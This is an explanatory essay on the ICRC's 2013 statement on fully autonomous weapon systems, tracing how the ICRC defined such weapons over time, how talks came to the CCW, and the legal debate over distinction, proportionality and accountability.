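# Kathleen Lawand's 2013 ICRC Statement on Fully Autonomous Weapon Systems

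## The ICRC, the Geneva seminar and the start of UN talks

In 2013 Kathleen Lawand, head of the arms unit of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), gave a statement on fully autonomous weapon systems at a seminar hosted by France's permanent mission in Geneva. The term then meant future weapons that would find and attack targets in changing surroundings with no human control. No army had fielded such a weapon, and no treaty dealt specifically with them. Within about a year, what had been a worry of a few roboticists, lawyers and philosophers became an item on the agenda of a UN arms treaty. The ICRC was still working out its own position when governments began to state theirs.

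### The ICRC and its standing

The ICRC is a neutral humanitarian organisation based in Geneva. Its staff work in armed conflicts, where they visit detainees, bring relief to civilians and talk confidentially with the warring armies and armed groups. The ICRC (2021) dates its founding to 1863 and describes itself as the origin of the Geneva Conventions and of the wider Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement. It also promotes the laws of war and tries to strengthen them, and Lawand's statement is part of that work.

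Governments have reasons to listen to the ICRC on the law. The Geneva Conventions of 1949, which every state has joined, name the ICRC and give it tasks such as visiting prisoners of war. ICRC lawyers prepared the drafts that diplomats used to negotiate those conventions and their 1977 Additional Protocols. Courts and military manuals cite the ICRC's commentaries on these treaties. The ICRC takes no side in any war, so a government cannot easily dismiss its reading of a rule as an enemy's argument.

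None of this lets the ICRC make law. It is a private association under Swiss law. Only states can conclude the treaties in question, and customary law comes from what states do and accept as obligatory. States sometimes challenge the ICRC's work. In 2006 the chief lawyers of the US State Department and the Pentagon wrote to the ICRC's president to dispute the methods behind its large study of customary rules. So no government has to agree when an ICRC official doubts that a future weapon could comply with the law, but the ICRC can raise questions that governments find awkward to ignore.

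Lawand ran the ICRC's work on weapons. She still held the post the following spring, when she was to present the ICRC's new summary report at the opening of the first UN expert meeting on autonomous weapons, according to the organization's *Autonomous weapons what role for humans* (2014).

### The rules a new weapon has to meet

International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the laws of war, limits how the parties to an armed conflict may fight and protects people who are not fighting or have stopped. It binds both sides equally, whoever started the war. IHL has no rule written for autonomous weapons, but the ICRC explained in *Armes autonomes*, a set of questions and answers dated 2 September 2013, that its long-standing rules apply to any new weapon that a state brings into an armed conflict. The debate over autonomous weapons is mostly about the rules on distinction, proportionality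 and precautions in attack.

Distinction is the rule that attacks may target only combatants and military objectives, never civilians or civilian objects. Uniforms and guns do not reliably show who may be attacked. Soldiers who surrender or are too badly wounded to fight are protected from attack. Civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in hostilities, but a hunter or a police officer may carry a weapon and remain protected.

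The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the attacker expects it to cause civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. A strike on a large ammunition depot may therefore be lawful even if the commander foresees some civilian casualties, while flattening an occupied apartment block to kill one lookout would not be. Proportionality depends on what the attacker could reasonably expect beforehand, not on how many people actually died.

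Precautions in attack are the practical steps that go with the other two rules. Those who plan and carry out an attack must do everything feasible to check that the target is a military one. They must choose weapons and methods that avoid or reduce civilian harm, and call off the attack if it becomes clear that the target is wrong or the harm would be excessive. The first Additional Protocol of 1977 sets out these duties in detail. States that have not joined it, including the United States, accept the core of these rules as customary law.

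### From a campaign to a UN mandate

Specialists had argued about armed robots for years before 2012, and several of them had founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control in 2009 to press for international action. In October 2012 that group and six other non-governmental organisations met in New York and agreed to set up a joint campaign. The next month, Human Rights Watch and the International Human Rights Clinic at Harvard Law School published *Losing Humanity*, the first detailed report on the subject by a non-governmental organisation. The 50-page report called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, which no one had yet built.

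Two days later the US Department of Defense issued the first national policy on autonomy in weapons, in the form of a directive. Human Rights Watch's *UN start international talks killer robots* (2013) describes the directive as requiring, for now, that a human be "in-the-loop" for decisions on lethal force unless senior officials waive the rule. This somewhat overstates the directive, which calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and leaves open how directly a human must be involved in the use of force. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, in *Our first year of campaigning* (2013), more carefully attributed the in-the-loop reading to "some views".

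The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations coordinated by Human Rights Watch, launched publicly in London on 23 April 2013. It demanded a treaty banning the development, production and use of weapons that could select and attack targets without human intervention. The campaign's *ICRC on new technologies and warfare* (2013) records that an ICRC representative attended the coalition's conference as an observer the day before the launch, and that the ICRC was consulting others on what IHL meant for these weapons. The ICRC had worked alongside non-governmental organisations on the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines and the 2008 convention on cluster munitions, so it had no general objection to banning a weapon.

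Christof Heyns made a second proposal the same spring. Heyns, a law professor, was the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions, an independent expert who reports to the UN Human Rights Council. Drawing on expert consultations in October 2012 and February 2013, he asked every state to adopt a national moratorium on what he called lethal autonomous robotics. A moratorium would halt the weapons while states decided what to do, without committing them to a permanent ban. The Arms Control Association (2013) reported that Heyns also wanted an international body to monitor the technology and set out longer-term options.

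Twenty states responded when he presented the report in Geneva on 30 May, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. None disputed that the matter was urgent. Several asked who would be responsible for a robot's actions, and whether a machine should ever decide to kill. The United Kingdom alone opposed a ban outright and held that existing law was enough. By the summer, governments had a demand for prohibition and a proposal for a pause to consider, along with the British position. An ICRC opinion on what existing law required would be relevant to all three.

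The forum for the next round of talks was in dispute. France favoured the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty that restricts or bans particular weapons through separate protocols. Its five protocols cover fragments that X-rays cannot detect, mines and booby traps, incendiary weapons, blinding lasers, and explosive remnants of war. The ICRC had helped prepare for the treaty by convening expert conferences at Lucerne and Lugano in the 1970s. In late 2013 the CCW had 117 states parties, including the countries most advanced in the relevant technology: the United States, China, Israel, Russia, South Korea and the United Kingdom.

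The convention had a mixed record. Its 1995 protocol banned blinding lasers before any army had used them, a precedent campaigners often cited. But CCW states decide by consensus, so a single state can block any proposal. *The Convention on Conventional Weapons and Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2014), by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, attributes the weak rules on landmines in 1996 and the failure on cluster munitions in 2006 to this requirement. Each result drove frustrated governments to negotiate a separate treaty outside the convention. The campaigners also feared that CCW delegates would spend years debating whether existing IHL was sufficient.

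France was well placed to press its preference because its ambassador to the Conference on Disarmament, Jean-Hugues Simon-Michel, was to chair the CCW's annual meeting that November. It made its case in statements collected in *More states speak out at UN* (2013) by the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. On 8 October the French delegation in New York asked for a disarmament forum that combined military, legal and technical expertise with the participation of all the states concerned. On 30 October, speaking as incoming chair, it added that the CCW met those criteria. The United States wanted a forum with "a primary focus on international humanitarian law issues" and named the CCW. Japan, Greece, Switzerland and the United Kingdom also backed the CCW. Costa Rica went further than most and asked states to consider national moratoria and to discuss an eventual prohibition.

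Talks in the Human Rights Council would have given more room to human rights law and to Heyns's proposed moratorium. The move to the CCW focused them on the laws of war, which suited military powers and made the ICRC's expertise hard to do without.

Simon-Michel put forward a draft mandate at informal consultations on 11 November. Eighteen states responded, nearly all in favour, and none objected. *Nations agree to take on killer robots!* (2013), from the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, reports that the states parties adopted it at 4:47 p.m. on 15 November. The mandate provided for one meeting of experts, from 13 to 16 May 2014, on the new technology behind what it called "lethal autonomous weapons systems". The chair would write the report "under his own responsibility", so participants did not have to approve its text. The mandate was modest, and it was deliberately broad because Simon-Michel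 regarded the meeting as a first attempt to define the problem.

Forty-four countries had by then spoken publicly on the subject, up from 20 in May. Many of them had asked only for a discussion, so the count does not measure support for a ban. The campaign claimed much of the credit for the decision, while the UN disarmament office's *Timeline of LAWS in the CCW* places the decision after Heyns's report and does not mention the campaign. The campaign and the report probably both helped. Later reports of the International Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement, such as *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022), date the Movement's own first appeal to 2013 as well, when its Council of Delegates called on states to "fully consider the potential humanitarian impact" of such weapons.

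### Lawand's statement and its date

Lawand spoke during this period, at a seminar hosted by the government that was steering the issue towards the CCW. Her statement built on a short passage about automated and autonomous weapons in the ICRC's 2011 report on challenges to the laws of war. It concerned weapons that did not yet exist, which would operate in changing surroundings without human control. She doubted that they could respect distinction and proportionality, since both rules require judgements about people and circumstances that no machine of the time could make. She then turned to the legal review that states already had to carry out for any new weapon, to check whether its use would break international law. She did not join the calls for a ban.

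The ICRC also set out its position that season in its questions and answers of 2 September, where it asked states not to use autonomous weapons unless they could guarantee respect for IHL. It also asked whether the programmer, the manufacturer or the commander who deployed the weapon would bear responsibility for a war crime. The wording is not Lawand's, and the document is not evidence that she put any particular point in the same way.

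Lawand probably gave her speech on 3 September 2013. The ICRC's web page for the statement, titled "Fully autonomous weapon systems", is dated 25 November 2013, ten days after the CCW decision, but its web address contains the figures "09-03". In the European order those would mean 9 March, before the campaign had started, but the ICRC put the month first in such addresses. The address for its *Autonomous weapons* (2014), the statement that opened its contribution to the UN expert meeting on 13 May 2014, contains "05-13". The address for the ICRC's *Déclaration du CICR aux Nations Unies sur les armes, 2013* (2013), a speech given in New York on 16 October, also ends in the date of the speech.

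On this evidence Lawand most likely spoke on 3 September 2013, and the ICRC published the text on 25 November. The two parallels are not conclusive, because in both the speech and the page have the same date, so the date in the web address could record when the document was first filed. But a delay of nearly twelve weeks in posting a speech is ordinary, and it is easier to explain than a September date in the web address of a speech given in late November. Early September also fits the surrounding events. The ICRC had published its questions and answers on 2 September, and France was sounding out other governments about a mandate that autumn. No programme or participant's report of the seminar has surfaced to confirm the day, and the campaign's own chronicle of the year does not mention the seminar.

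If the September date is right, Lawand was addressing governments about ten weeks before the CCW mandate, when they had not yet agreed to hold talks. The November date on the page makes her statement look like a response to that mandate.

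## What the ICRC meant by an autonomous weapon

Lawand built on a passage of less than a page in the ICRC's *International Humanitarian Law and the challenges of contemporary armed conflicts*. The ICRC prepared this report in October 2011 for the International Conference of the Red Cross and Red Crescent, which governments attend alongside the national Red Cross and Red Crescent societies. It was the third such report, after those of 2003 and 2007, and the ICRC meant it to prompt wider thinking about the problems that current wars posed for the law. Pages 36 to 40 cover new technologies, starting with cyber operations and then turning to three classes of weapon.

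### Remote controlled, automated and autonomous

A human operator activates, directs and fires a remote-controlled weapon from a distance. The ICRC's main example was the drone. Because a person fires the weapon, that person and their side in the conflict are clearly responsible for respecting IHL and for breaking off an attack that would violate it.

An automated weapon, once launched or put in place, detects a particular type of target on its own and then fires or explodes. The ICRC's examples include automated sentry guns, some anti-vehicle landmines, and sensor-fused munitions, which are shells or bombs that use their own sensors to find a target such as a tank. The designers decide in advance what the weapon will react to, but nobody picks out the individual target.

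The ICRC used "autonomous" only for a weapon that could "learn or adapt its functioning" as conditions around it changed. A "truly autonomous" system would need artificial intelligence that could apply international humanitarian law, which the ICRC thought might be impossible to program. Such systems had "not yet been weaponized", although research on them was receiving considerable funding.

This test concerns how a machine works and mentions neither targets nor human control. Read literally, it gives some odd results. A robot vehicle that learns its way across rough ground would count as autonomous even if a soldier fired its gun by remote control, while a mine that blows up the first truck to reach it would not. "Adapt" is also a loose word, since a missile that corrects its course when its target turns is adapting in the everyday sense. The ICRC must have meant something stronger, because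 it put target-seeking munitions in the automated class, but it did not explain how to distinguish adaptation from adjustment.

### What "fully" added in 2013

Lawand discussed "fully autonomous" weapon systems, a term that Human Rights Watch and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots had made familiar. These future weapons would operate in changing surroundings and without human control. The 2011 test already included changing surroundings, so "fully" adds the lack of human control. On this description, a drone with a pilot on the ground is not fully autonomous, however much of the flying it does for itself, and neither is a gun that waits for an operator's approval before it fires. A machine that does one narrow job in a fixed setting also seems to fall outside the description, even if it fires unaided.

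The ICRC's questions and answers of 2 September 2013 define autonomous weapons more fully, as weapons that would search for, select and attack targets with lethal force and without a human operator intervening. They "could" learn to adapt to changing circumstances, so learning was now a possible feature of such weapons rather than the test for them. No one had yet deployed one on a battlefield.

The paper also excluded drones from its definition, because people must select the targets and activate, direct and fire the weapons on board. It excluded missile defences because they operate within tight limits of space and time, while an autonomous weapon would operate beyond such limits. Some missile defences can select and shoot down an incoming rocket without anyone approving the shot, so human control cannot be the reason for excluding them. The ICRC's 2013 definition therefore had two parts,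 one about who selects the target and one about whether the weapon operates beyond tight limits of space and time, and a weapon could meet the first without meeting the second.

### Critical functions

The ICRC dropped the second part within seven months. From 26 to 28 March 2014, it brought experts from 21 states and 13 independent specialists to Geneva. For that meeting, according to its summary report (ICRC, 2014), it defined autonomous weapon systems as weapons "that can independently select and attack targets". The ICRC called acquiring, tracking, selecting and attacking targets the "critical functions" of a weapon, and it now defined autonomous weapons by their autonomy in these functions, regardless of whether they learned or how far they ranged. It also dropped the reference to lethal force, and in its statement to the UN meeting that May it spoke of control over "the use of force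 of any type".

The ICRC's definition resembled earlier ones. The US directive of November 2012 had defined an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can choose and engage targets with no further action by an operator. Heyns used almost the same words in his report of April 2013, which the ICRC reproduces in its online casebook. This similarity made it easier to compare the ICRC's views with those of governments and campaigners.

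The ICRC also had its own reason for the new test, telling the UN meeting that the legal and ethical concerns "are not limited to future technology". Under this test, some autonomous weapons were already in service, and the ICRC hoped that states would share their legal reviews of them. "Fully autonomous" now described only the most sophisticated machines, which would make complex decisions and adapt to their surroundings, and which still did not exist.

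The ICRC described autonomous weapons as already in use in 2014 because its definition had changed since 2013. The weapons themselves were mostly familiar ones, such as ship defences against missiles. Lawand's usage changed too. In June 2014 the ICRC (2014) quoted her as calling the possible absence of human control over "the critical functions of identifying and attacking targets" the central issue. In April 2016 she addressed the International Committee for Robot Arms Control in London. The ICRC's *Autonomous weapons systems* records her subject as weapons that select and fire on targets on their own, and does not call them "fully" autonomous.

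### Four weapons under three definitions

The differences are easier to see with particular weapons. The table shows whether each of four counts as autonomous under the ICRC's successive definitions.

| Weapon | 2011 report | September 2013 paper | 2014 definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone with a remote pilot | No, remote controlled | No, people select targets and fire | No, people control the critical functions |
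| Sentry gun that asks for a password | No, automated | Probably not, since it guards one spot | Yes, if it fires without approval |
| Munition that seeks tanks | No, automated | Probably not, since it searches briefly in a small area | Yes |
| Mobile robot that learns | Yes | Yes, if it selects and attacks targets itself | Yes, if it selects and attacks targets itself |

Armed drones fall outside the ICRC's definition because a person still decides what to attack. But in a background paper for the March 2014 meeting, the ICRC noted that these drones already appeared to use some automation in acquiring and tracking targets, though the paper did not necessarily reflect its institutional position. Acquiring and tracking are both on the ICRC's list of critical functions, so selecting and attacking must matter more to the definition.

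The sentry gun example comes from the 2011 report, where the gun challenges an intruder by voice and fires or holds its fire depending on the password. The September 2013 paper does not discuss sentry guns. Such a gun selects and attacks people without an operator, as the first part of that definition requires, but it stays in one place and does not go looking for anyone. The background paper describes the Samsung SGR-A1, which carries a machine gun and a grenade launcher and apparently has two modes. In one, it finds a target and requests authorisation from a remote operator to attack. In the other, it attacks by itself. Under the 2014 test, the same gun can therefore be autonomous in one mode and not in the other, which makes it hard to draw up a list of forbidden weapons but is sensible if the concern is human control.

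Specialists disagreed most about the tank-seeking munition. A gunner chooses an area, knowing that the munition will search for tanks there, and the munition selects which tank to attack. The background paper listed sensor-fused munitions among the weapons that already had some autonomy in selecting and attacking targets. A speaker at the same meeting, using the Pentagon's categories, gave homing munitions that hunt for tanks at a chosen location as an example of semi-autonomous weapons, because a human had selected the group of targets. The speaker classed some loitering munitions, which circle over a wider area until they find a target such as a radar station, as autonomous. So the disagreement is about whether choosing to attack any tanks in a particular area counts as selecting a target.

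All three definitions cover the learning robot if it also picks its own targets. If a soldier picks the targets and the robot learns only to navigate, just the 2011 definition covers it.

### The case for a narrow definition

A narrow definition keeps attention on the weapons that first worried people. A gun that shoots down rockets over the sea raises few of the fears raised by a machine that hunts people through a town. Navies depend on such guns, and governments that would discuss limits on the machines may refuse if they think the guns could be limited too. The learning test also has a technical basis, because a machine that changes its own behaviour in the field is harder to predict, and to test before use, than one that follows fixed rules. The test kept some support among lawyers. Sassóli (2014), in *Autonomous Weapons and International Humanitarian Law*, started from the ICRC's 2011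 wording even though he had spoken at the March meeting that replaced it. He was interested in systems that could one day recognise lawful targets, which a mine or a simple sentry gun is not designed to do.

Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, call this broad definition the "standard view" and point out that it includes radar-seeking missiles, missile interceptors and even landmines, some of which armies have used for decades. They add that it does not limit the term to machines, so a trained combat dog or a human soldier might qualify.

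### The case for a broad one

The best argument for a broad definition is in the 2011 report. The ICRC asked how an automated sentry gun would tell a civilian from a combatant, notice that someone was wounded, or deal with a person who did not understand the language of its challenge. It also asked how automated weapons in general could weigh the civilian harm from an attack. None of these questions depends on whether the machine learns. The ICRC distinguished automated weapons from autonomous ones but found much the same legal problems with both.

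The line is also hard to find in practice. One speaker in March 2014 distinguished automatic systems, which follow fixed rules, from autonomous ones, which reason from probabilities, but said that future military systems would probably be hybrids of the two. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) describes general acceptance in the literature that autonomy is a matter of degree. Because the learning test is based on sophistication, it would also miss a crude autonomous weapon, which might be more dangerous to civilians than a sophisticated one. The same 2014 speaker remarked that a developer willing to accept many failures and accidents could already build a weapon with full autonomy in selecting and attacking targets.

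Narrow definitions also make it easy for governments to renounce autonomous weapons. In 2017 the British defence ministry defined autonomous systems as "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", then stated that the United Kingdom had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any. No machine of the time came close to meeting that definition. The ministry later softened the wording. Lundgren and Wood use the case to argue that a definition should not settle in advance whether autonomous weapons exist. They object to learning as a requirement on similar grounds. A weapon that rewrites its own program in the field would almost certainly fail the testing it needs before lawful use, so a definition that requires learning also decides in advance whether autonomous weapons are lawful.

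The second objection applies to the ICRC's 2011 test. The first applies less well, because the ICRC raised its legal questions about automated weapons too and so gave no government an excuse to ignore them. On balance the 2014 test suits the ICRC's purpose better, since the rules of IHL in question concern attacks, and the test is based on who or what decides on the attack. But under the 2014 test, calling a weapon autonomous no longer shows whether it is acceptable. That depends on what the weapon is for, what it can hit and where it will operate. The limits of space and time that kept missile defences out of the 2013 definition still matter, because they may make a particular autonomous weapon tolerable.

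### The definition in 2026

The ICRC has kept the broad test and added an explanation. In a position paper, the ICRC (2026) defines autonomous weapon systems as those that, after activation, "can select and engage one or more targets" with no further human involvement. Signals from the surroundings and a "generalized target profile" set off the strike, so the user cannot know beforehand exactly who or what the weapon will hit, or when and where. By this reasoning the tank-seeking munition is autonomous, because "tank" is a profile and the gunner does not know which tank it will hit. The ICRC also now cites warships' anti-missile defences as an example of autonomous weapons in use, reversing its September 2013 position.

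The US Defense Department, Human Rights Watch and many scholars share the main idea of the ICRC's definition. In 2026 the CCW's group of governmental experts agreed on a definition close to the American one, but only for *lethal* systems, those able to engage a target "in a way that results in loss of life". Lundgren and Wood think this qualification narrows the definition very little, because debris from an intercepted missile can also kill people on the ground.

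The term "fully autonomous" still carries the older meaning. In August 2026, Al-Monitor quoted Laurent Gisel, who heads the ICRC unit responsible for arms and the conduct of hostilities, as saying that autonomous weapons "are already used in the battlefield". The same article cited experts who knew of no confirmed case of a *fully* autonomous weapon directly targeting people.

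## Whether a machine could respect distinction and proportionality

An autonomous weapon may attack a target that no person has picked out. The rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions still govern that attack, and a person or a machine has to apply them. Lawand argued that these rules call for judgements about particular people and situations, and that nobody had shown that a machine then available or foreseeable could make such judgements. She concluded that there was serious doubt whether fully autonomous weapons could comply with IHL.

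### How firmly the ICRC put each step

The premise about the law is the strongest. The proportionality rule in the 1977 Protocol does not specify how many deaths are excessive or how much a bridge or a radar station is worth, so the attacker has to judge each case.

The premise about machines came from the ICRC's 2011 report, where it called the development of an autonomous weapon that could implement IHL a "monumental programming challenge that may well prove impossible". The ICRC wrote that teaching such a weapon to tell a civilian from a combatant "would appear to be a formidable task", and that it was "hard to imagine" how the weapon would judge military advantage, proportionality or precautions in changing circumstances. The wording is guarded, and somewhat more pessimistic about proportionality than about distinction. The passage cites no experiment or engineering study, so it is best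 read as informed scepticism. In May 2014 the ICRC quoted Lawand repeating the "monumental programming challenge" line almost word for word, about whether a weapon could tell civilians from combatants and cancel a disproportionate attack.

The ICRC doubted that fully autonomous weapons could comply with international humanitarian law (IHL), but it did not conclude that they were illegal. In its questions and answers of 2 September 2013, the ICRC wrote that it was so far hard to know how such weapons could distinguish civilians from combatants. On 16 October, it told the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee that it was unclear whether they could ever be used in keeping with IHL. In a version of the questions and answers from after March 2014, the ICRC went further, expressing "serious doubts" about compliance "in all but the narrowest of scenarios and the simplest of environments" because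 of current and foreseeable technology.

A state that wants a new weapon must make sure that it can use the weapon lawfully, and the ICRC asked states not to use autonomous weapons unless they could guarantee this. On that view, developers must show that they have built a lawful machine. Doubt was therefore enough for the ICRC's purpose, without proof that such a machine is impossible.

### The wounded fighter, the hunter and the farmer

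The ICRC's examples for distinction are all people whose legal status is hard to judge from their appearance. A soldier lying in a ditch with a rifle beside him may be taking aim or may be unconscious, and the law forbids attacking him if he is unconscious. The two cases can look much alike to a camera or a heat sensor, but his legal status depends on whether he is still able and willing to fight.

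Recognizing surrender also requires judging intention. A fighter may raise his hands, wave a cloth or drop his weapon and walk forward, and some fighters fake surrender to draw an enemy closer. The ICRC said in its September 2013 paper that an autonomous weapon would lack the human discernment and experience needed to assess a genuine attempt to surrender. A programmed rule that raised hands always mean surrender would miss a man whose arm is broken, and an enemy who learned of the rule could exploit it.

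The hunter and the police officer pose the opposite difficulty because they carry guns but are still protected from attack. A machine that attacked everyone with a rifle would kill them both. One that attacked only people in enemy uniform would spare them but would be of little use against guerrillas who don't wear uniforms. A soldier on the spot might notice that it is hunting season, or that the armed man is directing traffic. Such clues are much harder to list in advance than afterwards, which is a large part of why the programming is difficult.

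Civilians who take part in fighting lose their protection only while they do so. A farmer digging beside a road at night may be burying a bomb or clearing a drain. If he is burying a bomb, soldiers may attack him, but once he stops taking part he is in principle protected again. Lawyers disagree about exactly when participation begins and ends, so an engineer would have to program an unsettled rule. The ICRC published guidance in 2009, but its 2011 report acknowledges that others rejected some of the recommendations.

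If there is doubt whether someone is a civilian, the law requires the attacker to treat that person as one. A designer could apply this rule by having the machine hold fire whenever its confidence fell below some level. But that confidence would have to be well founded, and a system developed without examples of hunters may classify one as a fighter with great confidence.

Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher, who both taught law at the US Naval War College, thought that critics underrated the available technology. They pointed out in *Out of the Loop* (2013) that modern sensors could measure an object's size, shape and speed, identify its engine type and material, and intercept its communications. Some could track a target for long periods. This answers the critics well for tanks and warships, which have distinctive engines and few civilian lookalikes. It helps a little with the farmer,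 since a machine that had recorded him unloading explosives would have better evidence than a patrol that found him digging. It helps much less with identifying the wounded soldier or the man trying to surrender.

They also argued that the law may not demand more of autonomous weapons than of weapons with human operators. Fighters have disguised themselves as civilians for centuries, and rifles remain legal even though soldiers are sometimes fooled. This is a fair point and rules out perfection as the standard, but the ICRC's hard cases do not depend on that standard. Soldiers sometimes confuse hunters with fighters, but they know what a hunter is. The ICRC was asking whether a machine could draw the distinction at all.

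### Proportionality and the bridge

Proportionality is harder for a machine because much of the relevant information is not at the target. Suppose an enemy armoured brigade is driving towards a bridge to relieve a besieged town. A commander plans to destroy the bridge before the brigade gets there, and expects the blast to kill five civilians in the houses beside it. Stopping the brigade may decide the battle, so a reasonable commander could conclude that the deaths would not be excessive.

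At noon the garrison in the town surrenders and the brigade turns back. The enemy still occasionally sends supply trucks over the bridge, so it remains a military objective, but destroying it would only force a few trucks onto a longer road. The five deaths the commander still expects would now be excessive, so the attack would be unlawful.

A weapon circling above the bridge would detect no change in the bridge or the houses. To reach the right answer, it would need information showing why the commander wanted the bridge destroyed, that the garrison had surrendered many kilometres away, and that the brigade had turned round. It would also need data on whether the trucks had another route and how many people were at home. It would then have to weigh five lives against a delay to some trucks, which have no common unit of measure.

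A computer could do parts of this. Armed forces already use software to estimate how many civilians a given bomb might kill, and a headquarters could send the weapon news of the surrender. A commander could also weigh the attack beforehand and set limits, such as no more than five expected civilian deaths and no attack after noon. The weapon would then count people and check the time, while the commander would still judge what the bridge was worth. This works only while the commander's assumptions hold. If the garrison surrenders at ten, the limits would still allow an attack until noon, so somebody has to be able to contact the weapon.

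Precautions in attack raise the same problem, because attackers must cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes clear that it would break the rules. A weapon that nobody can recall would have to do this itself. If it were attacking a bridge, for example, it would need to recognise that an approaching bus could make the attack unlawful and that waiting two minutes would let the bus pass. Attackers must also choose the means of attack least dangerous to civilians, which may be a weapon that the machine does not carry.

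### Deserts and the high seas

Schmitt and Thurnher's main objection to Human Rights Watch's 2012 report is legal. They distinguish rules that make a weapon unlawful in itself from rules about how a force may use a lawful weapon. For example, a biological weapon is illegal even against enemy troops, while a rifle is legal, although shooting a prisoner with it is a crime. A weapon is unlawful for being indiscriminate only if a force could not use it in any circumstances without putting civilians at excessive risk.

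Schmitt and Thurnher gave the example of the SCUD, an inaccurate missile that Iraq fired in the Gulf War of 1990–91. Iraq acted unlawfully when it launched SCUDs towards cities, because they could not reliably hit the military objectives there, but it could lawfully have fired them at troops in open desert. Schmitt and Thurnher argued that, by the same reasoning, a force could lawfully use an autonomous weapon "completely incapable" of telling a civilian from a combatant to attack a tank formation in a remote desert, or use one from warships on the high seas far from shipping routes.

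This is right about the law on civilians, and it defeats the claim that every such weapon would be illegal. The ICRC had not made that claim, and it later conceded much the same point by making an exception for narrow scenarios and simple environments. In March 2014 the ICRC's experts also discussed weapons already in service that operated in simple and predictable settings. In its later questions and answers, the ICRC described these weapons as mostly fixed in place, active for short periods and aimed mainly at munitions or vehicles.

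But the example leaves out wounded and surrendering fighters, who are protected in an empty desert as much as in a city. A weapon that cannot recognise surrender may kill a tank crew climbing out with their hands up, even with no civilians nearby. Deserts also have herders and refugees, and fishing boats stray from their usual routes, so someone has to check that the area is empty of civilians and will stay empty.

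Human Rights Watch replied on more practical grounds in *Making the Case* (2016), arguing that a few narrow lawful uses do not justify a weapon that armies would probably use more widely once they had it. Defenders of cluster munitions had also pointed to targets in unpopulated deserts, but even generally responsible armed forces later used them in populated areas. The argument relies on a prediction about how armies would behave, so it supports a new treaty better than it supports the view that existing law already forbids fully autonomous weapons.

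Schmitt and Thurnher also called a ban premature. They wrote that no fully autonomous weapon had moved beyond the design stage and that critics were guessing at what one would be like. They argued that a ban might rule out a machine that would harm fewer civilians than the weapons it replaced. They praised the ICRC for "sagely" advising time to study the issues before drawing conclusions, so at least some opponents of a ban welcomed the ICRC's caution in 2013.

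Their case also rests on guesses. They expected future weapons to have general artificial intelligence with "human-like cognitive abilities", but admitted in a footnote that experts disagreed about whether or when it would arrive. Elsewhere they said that, for the foreseeable future, autonomous weapons would attack only targets that met preset criteria, inside areas set by human operators. The second forecast is more modest and better fits the weapons of the time. Under it, the people who set the criteria and the areas would also make most of the legal judgements.

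### Robots that do not hate or fear

Sassóli, a law professor who had worked in war zones, was at first hopeful about autonomous weapons. He had seen many violations by people and none by robots, though he granted that there were no robots in the wars he witnessed. He thought it more reasonable to expect respect for the law from a designer in a peaceful workplace than from a soldier under fire. He argued that a robot does not hate, tire or fear for its life. It can also take in more information than a person and wait until the last moment, when it is clear that the target is lawful.

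The ICRC had already conceded in its 2011 report that a programmer might in theory make an autonomous weapon behave "more ethically and more cautiously" than a human being, because emotions and the loss of comrades would not affect a robot. It added that soldiers' own record of respecting IHL was "far from perfect, to say the least". It also noted that there was no evidence yet that such a weapon was possible.

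A robot's ability to wait is an advantage. A soldier at a checkpoint may shoot at a car that does not slow down because waiting could get him killed, while a robot can let the car come closer and see whether the driver is just confused. The army has to accept that it will lose some robots this way. Waiting helps only if the machine can interpret what it sees, and it could watch the hunter all afternoon and still mistake him for a fighter.

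Sassóli's argument is strongest for crimes of hatred, revenge and panic. The ICRC was worried about failures of understanding, which a machine could often commit even if it never acted out of emotion. In September 2013 the ICRC pointed out that autonomous weapons would lack compassion as well as anger, and Human Rights Watch made a similar reply in 2016, arguing that human emotions can restrain killing. A soldier may refuse an order to fire on a crowd, but a robot that does what its programmers and commanders intend would fire. The benefit Sassóli hoped for therefore depends on the intentions of the people in charge.

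This is an empirical dispute that neither side had the evidence to settle in 2014, and the ICRC's expert meeting that March did not resolve it. Participants acknowledged that it would be difficult to program the qualitative judgements the rules require, and the ICRC said it was also unclear how anyone could adequately test such weapons.

### Who answers, and who decides on life and death

In its October 2013 statement, the ICRC said that even if engineers one day solved the technical problem completely, there would still be a fundamental question about whether public conscience would allow machines the power of life and death on the battlefield. It also asked who would be responsible if the use of an autonomous weapon led to a war crime.

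The ICRC named the programmer, the manufacturer and the commander who deployed the weapon as those who might be held responsible, since a machine cannot stand trial. Each might have a defence. War crimes generally require some form of intent or knowledge, and a commander who had good reason to trust the weapon may have had neither. The programmer may have finished work years earlier with no particular attack in mind. The ICRC asked whether it would be legal or ethical to deploy the weapons at all if nobody could determine responsibility as IHL requires. Heyns had raised the lack of an adequate system of legal accountability in his report to the UN Human Rights Council that spring.

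Assigning responsibility is less difficult than it first looks. A commander who sends a weapon into a crowded town knowing that it cannot recognise civilians is no harder to blame than one who shells the town, and the state that deploys the weapon is answerable for what its forces do. The ICRC took some account of this in its later questions and answers, where it asked who would be legally responsible "beyond the responsibility of those deploying these systems". Responsibility is hard to assign when a weapon fails in a way that nobody foresaw and nobody was careless in missing. Ordinary weapons malfunction too, but a machine that chooses its own targets can fail in more ways.

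The question about conscience has a legal basis in the Martens Clause, which dates from the Hague peace conference of 1899. Under the clause, people remain protected by "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" where treaties have no specific rule. Lawyers disagree about whether the clause can make a weapon unlawful by itself, and there is no agreed way to find out what public conscience dictates. In 2013 the ICRC posed the question without answering it. The following May, Lawand spoke of "deep discomfort" with letting machines make such decisions, which is a widespread feeling rather than a legal test. By March 2019 the ICRC (2019) was suggesting to the CCW's governmental experts that public conscience might require limits on autonomous weapons that target people.

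The objection that only a person should decide to kill another person would stand even if a machine followed every rule better than a soldier. A lower error rate may still be decisive for people who care mainly about how many civilians die.

### From the machine's judgement to the user's

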